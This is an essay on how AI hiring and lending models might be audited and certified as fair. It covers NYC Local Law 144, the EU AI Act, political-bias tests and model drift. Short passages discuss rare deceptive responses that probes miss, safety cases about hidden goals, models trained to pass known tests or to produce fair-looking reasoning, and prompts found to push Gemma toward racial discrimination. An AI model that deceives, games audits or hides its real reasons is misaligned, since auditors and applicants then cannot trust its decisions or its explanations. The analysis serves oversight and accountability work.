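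Dasdan and colleagues warn against reading much into either figure. Neurons without ethical labels may jointly carry out moral reasoning, so a small share doesn't mean that ethics plays a small part. A strongly active neuron may also have no influence on the answer. Even an experiment showing that a neuron did influence the answer wouldn't settle which considerations should count. Employment law lists the attributes employers may not use, but no comparable list covers every decision a general-purpose model might make.

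### Failures too rare to average

Fairness audits usually estimate an average. If a model's gap between men and women falls from 3 percentage points to 1.5, many people are better off. Astra's flag count, half of Sol's, is also a real improvement. But the worst alignment failures might happen once in millions of tasks and do more harm than all the minor ones together, so we can learn little about them from an average. Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, objects in *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* to drawing general conclusions about alignment from counts of flags on mundane tasks.

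As in hiring, passing a series of tests without a failure only shows that the failure rate is probably below some limit, but certifying alignment requires a much lower limit. To be 95 percent confident that serious failures occur in fewer than one in a million tasks, a developer would need about three million tests without one, and the model would have to behave the same way in those tests as in real tasks.

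Rare deception remains hard to identify even when a developer looks inside the model. Suppose ten of every million responses are deceptive, and the developer uses a probe as accurate as the one for Llama. It would flag nearly all ten, along with about 10,000 honest responses, so only about one flag in a thousand would be correct. An auditor of hiring software can tolerate a noisy measurement because the errors tend to cancel out over many applicants, but a developer looking for ten responses in a million has to check every flag.

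Some researchers want developers to make a broader argument, called a safety case. Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) write in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* that it should convincingly show, with evidence, that the risk of harm is within an acceptable bound. Anthropic chose the weaker term "risk report" for its document on Claude Opus 4, even though it judged the risk of catastrophic sabotage to be very low. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, a talk about the report, explains that safety cases in other fields rest on rigorous methods and decades of failure statistics. Developers have no such record for models with hidden goals, so they can't yet say how often an audit that finds nothing has missed a hidden goal.

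## What should a certificate of fairness rest on?

Developers may not have a record of how often alignment audits fail, but employers already use AI to screen applicants, and some governments ask for evidence that such systems are fair. New York City asks for selection rates, the European Union asks how the developer prepared its data, and the US government, under an executive order, asks what the developer intended.

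### What existing schemes accept as evidence

New York City's Local Law 144 applies the output standard to group rates. The *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), issued by the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, requires auditors to calculate impact ratios by sex, race, and combinations of the two, such as Hispanic women. Auditors must normally use records of real applicants, which may come from several employers that use the same software. An employer can't use software whose last audit is more than a year old.

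The rule sets no passing score. In one of its worked examples, a tool rates applicants for "culture fit", and Asian women score above the median only a third as often as the highest-scoring groups. DCWP's *AEDT FAQ* confirms that this law doesn't require the employer to act on such a result. The department's complaint page, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, lists missing audits, summaries and notices as grounds for complaint, but not a low ratio.

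For software that gives scores, auditors count how many people in each group score above the median, whatever cutoff the employer uses. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is then 1.00. If the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 15 of them are men, women are interviewed at a third of the rate men are, but the audit won't show this.

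Missing information about applicants can also hide a disparity, as Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues found in *Auditing the Audits* (2025), an analysis of 116 audits under the law. Suppose an employer selects 200 of 400 men and 180 of 400 women, for a ratio of 0.90. The employer also selects 20 of another 200 applicants, who did not state their sex. If all 200 were women, the true ratio would be 0.67.

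*Null Compliance* (2024) uses the name "disparate impact audits" instead of the law's "bias audits", because the audits cover only that kind of bias, and only for race and gender. According to Gerchick and colleagues, that study collected 386 published ratios, and 96 percent were above 0.80. But employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers their software, so an employer that gets a bad result might conclude that the law doesn't apply and publish nothing. Gerchick and colleagues found audits for only about 2 percent of Fortune 500 companies.

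In December 2025, the state comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible violations at 32 companies, while the department had found one among the same companies.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 focuses more on how a developer builds a system. It classifies AI for hiring and judging creditworthiness as high-risk. Article 10 requires developers of high-risk systems to use relevant and sufficiently representative data, look for biases in the data that could lead to discrimination, and take steps against them. Developers of hiring systems will generally assess their own compliance. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them until December 2, 2027, for uses such as hiring and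 credit.

Article 10 concerns the process that produced the model, so it doesn't fit neatly under the output, reasons or representation standard. Other parts of the act are closer to the reasons standard, because they entitle people to an explanation of the role a high-risk system played in some decisions about them. Article 10 doesn't require a model to contain no information about race or sex. It even lets developers process sensitive data such as ethnicity, under strict conditions, to find and correct bias.

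President Trump's Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (July 2025), requires truthful answers and ideological neutrality from language models that federal agencies buy. Developers may not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in a model's outputs unless the user asks for such judgments or can readily see them.

The restriction is closer to the intent test for disparate treatment than to the representation standard, although the word "encode" might suggest the latter. Suppose two models give identical, slanted answers. One picked up the slant from its training text without anyone wanting it, while the other was deliberately trained to have it. Only the second model's developer has intentionally encoded a judgment, although false answers from either model could breach the requirement of truthfulness. Developers can show compliance with documents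 such as specifications, test results and the model's standing instructions, and under the order, officials should avoid demanding model weights where practical.

### Tests of political even-handedness

The tests that developers publish measure outputs. For *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), Anthropic wrote 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. A pair might ask for one essay defending the Democrats' health policy and another defending the Republicans'. A grading model judged whether the two answers were equally thorough and helpful. Gemini 2.5 Pro was even-handed in 97 percent of pairs, Grok 4 in 96 percent, Claude Opus 4.1 in 95 percent, GPT-5 in 89 percent and Llama 4 Maverick in 66 percent. The grader was Anthropic's own Claude Sonnet 4.5, though the company also tried other graders, including GPT-5.

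OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) used about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with five versions of each question, from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. Its grader checked for faults such as covering only one side or presenting a political opinion as the model's own. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01 percent of ChatGPT's ordinary responses showed signs of political bias. That figure isn't comparable with Anthropic's scores, because most ordinary conversations have nothing to do with politics.

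Both tests resemble the paired test of names, but they are harder to interpret. Daniel and Danielle should get the same decision, but essays for opposite policies should differ, so someone has to judge whether they are equally good. If the evidence on a factual question favors one side, two equally confident essays may not be equally accurate. Neither test can show whether a developer complied with the executive order's ban on intentional encoding, because an unintended slant would lower a model's score as much as a deliberate one.

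### The case for looking inside

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) says that auditors need at least black-box access, meaning they can submit inputs and see outputs, because such tests work on any kind of model and give concrete evidence about the system being audited. It also says the results are guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice, but this is true only if the auditor's inputs match those used in practice. In Karvonen and Marks's experiment, a few paragraphs about the employer created a gap that a simpler test had missed.

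Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors need access to more than a model's outputs. White-box access would let auditors examine the model's weights and activations and train it further. "Outside-the-box" access would give them the training data, documentation and results of the developer's own tests.

One argument against relying on black-box tests is that developers who know what a test contains can train a model to pass it without fixing the underlying problem. Another is that black-box auditors can't distinguish a model's own behavior from the effects of the filters around it. If a filter blocks biased answers in one product, a company that buys the model without the filter gets no protection from them.

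White-box access can also improve output tests. An auditor with the weights can calculate how small changes to an input would affect the answer, and use this to search for inputs that cause failures. The search is harder with text than with images, because words can't change by tiny amounts, but it may still find failures that a person wouldn't think to look for. Any failure it finds is a biased decision on an actual input, so the auditor doesn't have to interpret the model's activations to show the bias.

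Casper and colleagues also hope that internal evidence can show that a problem is absent. In their example, an auditor worries that a model will agree with whatever politics its user holds. If no classifier could tell from the model's activations whether the user had said she was conservative or liberal, that would be stronger evidence against this behavior than a set of test conversations. But a capable model will almost always encode what a user has just told it, so this evidence will rarely be available.

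Tripathy and Buckmann propose two-layer audits, which would analyze a model's representations in addition to running the usual output tests. Regulators could require a developer to repeat Tripathy and Buckmann's steering experiment on its own model, at the layers that matter most, and show that decisions don't systematically change.

They also want developers to show that a model still treats people equally under hostile prompts and after further training. In their trial, they had another model search for instructions that would make Gemma reject Black-named applicants without openly asking for discrimination. Under the most effective prompt, Gemma approved 38 percent of white-named applicants and 10 percent of Black-named ones, but that prompt told Gemma to consider applicants' names. Two others that did not mention names produced gaps of about 8 and 2 percentage points. Those smaller gaps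 should worry an honest lender more, because the lender might write similar instructions without meaning to discriminate.

### Practical objections

An employer that rents a commercial model can't show the model's activations to an auditor, because only the developer has access to them. Developers may object that outside access would expose trade secrets. Casper and colleagues answer that auditors could run their analyses remotely on the developer's computers without copying the model, or work at the developer's offices, much as international inspectors visit nuclear sites. Confidentiality agreements and rules on conflicts of interest already protect secrets in financial audits. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet worked out how to build a remote system that is both secure and flexible enough.

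These safeguards deal with leaks, but a developer may also fear what an honest auditor would find. Casper and colleagues note that an audit could expose poor risk management and lead to legal liability, so they expect developers to limit access unless the law requires them to grant it. But legal power doesn't always solve the problem. Chien and colleagues, who studied 15 American enforcement actions over algorithmic discrimination, warn that companies often give investigators incomplete or inconsistent information, sometimes because they kept poor records.

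Even with full access to a model, auditors who use different methods could reach different verdicts. An auditor who used only Tripathy and Buckmann's search for race-related features, and not their steering, might have passed Gemma. Llama gave incoherent answers under steering, which would be hard to count as either a pass or a fail.

Regulators also have no agreed threshold for failing a model on its representations, whereas auditors of selection rates have a crude one in the four-fifths guideline. A regulator who tests models by steering would have to choose how strongly to steer. Gemma would fail under the strongest steering in the mortgage experiment, but would probably pass if the steering had an effect closer to that of changing a name. A rule against any trace of race in the activations would avoid that choice, but almost every language model that processes names would fail it, so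 the certificate wouldn't help an employer choose between a model that discriminates and one that doesn't.

### How long a certificate lasts

A certificate can also become inaccurate because the model changes. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) asked language models whether to invest in a startup, and how much, changing only the founder's name and university. The study made 248,400 requests over 13 months, beginning with four models in September 2025. A year later, the developers had retired two of those models, and a third was no longer available through the service Facchini had used. Only OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was still available under the same name.

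The most consistent bias was a preference for founders who attended elite universities such as Harvard and Oxford. It appeared in all 16 runs, including those with newer models. Education is not a protected attribute, and Facchini does not call the preference unfair. But the models also favored female founders in every run, by very small to moderate amounts.

GPT-4.1's preferences changed under the same model name. The average advantage of an elite education fell from about €17,000 to €13,000, and an advantage for French names disappeared. A change this large in the overall pattern would rarely occur by chance (p = 0.005), but no single preference had clearly changed once Facchini corrected for testing nine of them and allowed for the small number of names. There is also no record of which version of the model produced the 2025 responses. Facchini reran each of the 2026 models only once,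 so the study doesn't show how much results normally vary between runs.

A bias can also persist in a different form. The older DeepSeek model funded founders from elite universities 7 percentage points more often than other founders, and when it invested, it gave them about €30,000 more. Its successor funded them 33 points more often and gave them about €9,000 more. An audit that measured only the size of investments would have found a large improvement.

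Employers may get little warning of such changes. Facchini found that companies promise anywhere from no notice to six months' notice before retiring a model, and that no contract guaranteed a stable model. In the two cases where Facchini could compare promise and practice, Mistral and OpenAI each gave three months' notice instead of the promised six. In October 2026, Google began redirecting requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash, and announced this in a changelog. A New York employer could still rely on an audit of the old model for up to a year.

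Facchini recommends that every response identify the model version that produced it, and that any change of model trigger a new audit. The study also suggests auditing a developer's successive models as a family. That would help with a bias that persists across versions, such as the preference for elite universities. But the size of that preference varied between versions, and its size determines whether a tool meets a test such as the four-fifths guideline. An employer that runs an open model on its own computers can avoid the problem by keeping the same version.

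### What an auditor could truthfully certify

Suppose an auditor runs a strict paired test under realistic conditions, checks whether the model's stated reasons are faithful, and searches its activations for signs that it uses race or sex. What the auditor can then state depends on the combination of results.

| Paired test | Stated reasons | Internal tests | What the auditor could certify |
|---|---|---|---|
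| Pass | Pass | Pass | Names rarely or never changed decisions in these conditions, and no other test gave grounds for concern |
| Pass | Pass | Fail | The same result for names, but steering can disturb it, so the employer should retest after any change |
| Pass | Fail | Pass | The same result for names, but the employer shouldn't give applicants the model's explanations |
| Fail | Fail | Fail | Names change decisions, the reasons hide this, and engineers have somewhere to begin a repair |
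| Fail | Fail | Pass | Names change decisions, and the internal tests missed the cause |

The table leaves out models that fail the paired test but pass on reasons. If a model rejects an applicant because she has a woman's name, a faithful reason would have to cite her sex or something else the name suggests, and neither would be legitimate. The effect of the name must also pass through the model's activations, so passing an internal test can't outweigh a clear failure in the paired test. Before treating a failure as clear, the auditor would have to repeat the paired test to rule out random variation, and use several names to make sure that the model is responding to sex and not to age or class.

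The model with the five-year rule passes every test in the first row but selects men and women at different rates. For a model like this, the auditor could also certify the size of the gap and the rule that causes it.

Even in the first row, the auditor could not give the model an unqualified certificate of fairness. An accurate certificate would specify the model version, the prompt, the kind of applicants, the attributes tested and the date, and give an upper limit on the share of decisions that an applicant's name might alter.

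### How the purpose changes the standard

An employer that wants permission to use a model for one purpose can test it with its own prompt, applications and cutoff. Output tests are the best evidence in this case because they can closely match the conditions in which the model will work. If the employer plans to send applicants the model's explanations, the auditor should also test whether those explanations are faithful. Internal tests add less, although they could help the employer decide how often to retest.

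A developer that wants approval for many uses can't test every customer's prompt. Training records and internal tests are more valuable here, since they may reveal a problem that would affect many customers. But a mistaken approval would also do more damage, and internal methods are not yet reliable enough to replace local tests. A developer could certify what it found and require each customer to test its own use. The AI Act similarly requires a company that sells a high-risk system to monitor it throughout its life, even if another company supplies the underlying model. Facchini points out that the act doesn't seem to require the supplier to give notice before changing that model.

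The evidence needed to assign liability depends on the law. In 2021, New York's financial regulator investigated complaints that the Apple Card's lending rules discriminated against women. Chien and colleagues report that the regulator analyzed lending outcomes statistically and that the bank identified the factors behind each complainant's result, such as missed payments. The regulator found no unlawful discrimination. It could rely on those factors because they came from a conventional credit model, whereas a language model's explanation of its own decision would have to be tested by experiment. A claim based on intent would depend more on emails and design records. Those records matter more for American lenders now that federal regulators have rejected disparate impact.

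Fixing an unfair model requires evidence about what causes the unfairness. In a Massachusetts case that Chien and colleagues describe, rental applicants alleged that SafeRent's screening scores disadvantaged Black and Hispanic people with housing vouchers, partly because the scores did not properly account for the rent that a voucher guarantees. SafeRent settled in 2024 for $2.28 million and agreed to change how its software treats voucher holders. Rejection rates could have shown the harm, but not that the scores failed to account for the guaranteed rent.

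Engineers can also repair a system without finding the exact cause. Many models may predict equally well but treat groups differently, so a developer could train several and choose the one with the smallest gap between groups. Chien and colleagues say that researchers still lack an efficient way to search for such models. Whatever the method, someone has to check the result. When Meta settled a federal case over housing advertisements in 2022, it agreed to reduce differences in sex and estimated race between the people eligible to see an advertisement and those who saw it. That target concerns outputs, though meeting it required changing the system that delivered the advertisements.

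### One standard or several?

The case for certifying outputs alone is strongest when a certificate permits a particular use. Different auditors can repeat the same output test, and the test doesn't become obsolete when engineers invent a new kind of model. A single standard also prevents a seller from publishing whichever of three results looks best. If a model had to pass all three standards, and one were the strict representation standard, a developer might damage a model that treats applicants equally just to remove information about sex from its activations.

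The case for using several standards is that any single measure can miss a bias or encourage developers to move it elsewhere. The DeepSeek models show how this could happen even when nobody is trying to deceive an auditor. Tests with different weaknesses are less likely to all miss the same problem. But the tests are not fully independent, because training a model to pass a known output test may also teach it to write reasoning that looks fair.

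A certificate could use all three kinds of evidence without giving them equal authority. Output tests would determine whether an employer may use the model. If the model failed a test of its reasons, the employer couldn't rely on its explanations. A suspicious internal result would require more output tests under the conditions most likely to produce unequal decisions. Regulators would then have to agree on when an internal result justifies more testing, but not on a failing level for activations. Small employers couldn't afford internal tests and often couldn't get the necessary access, so developers would have to test each new version and share the results with their customers.
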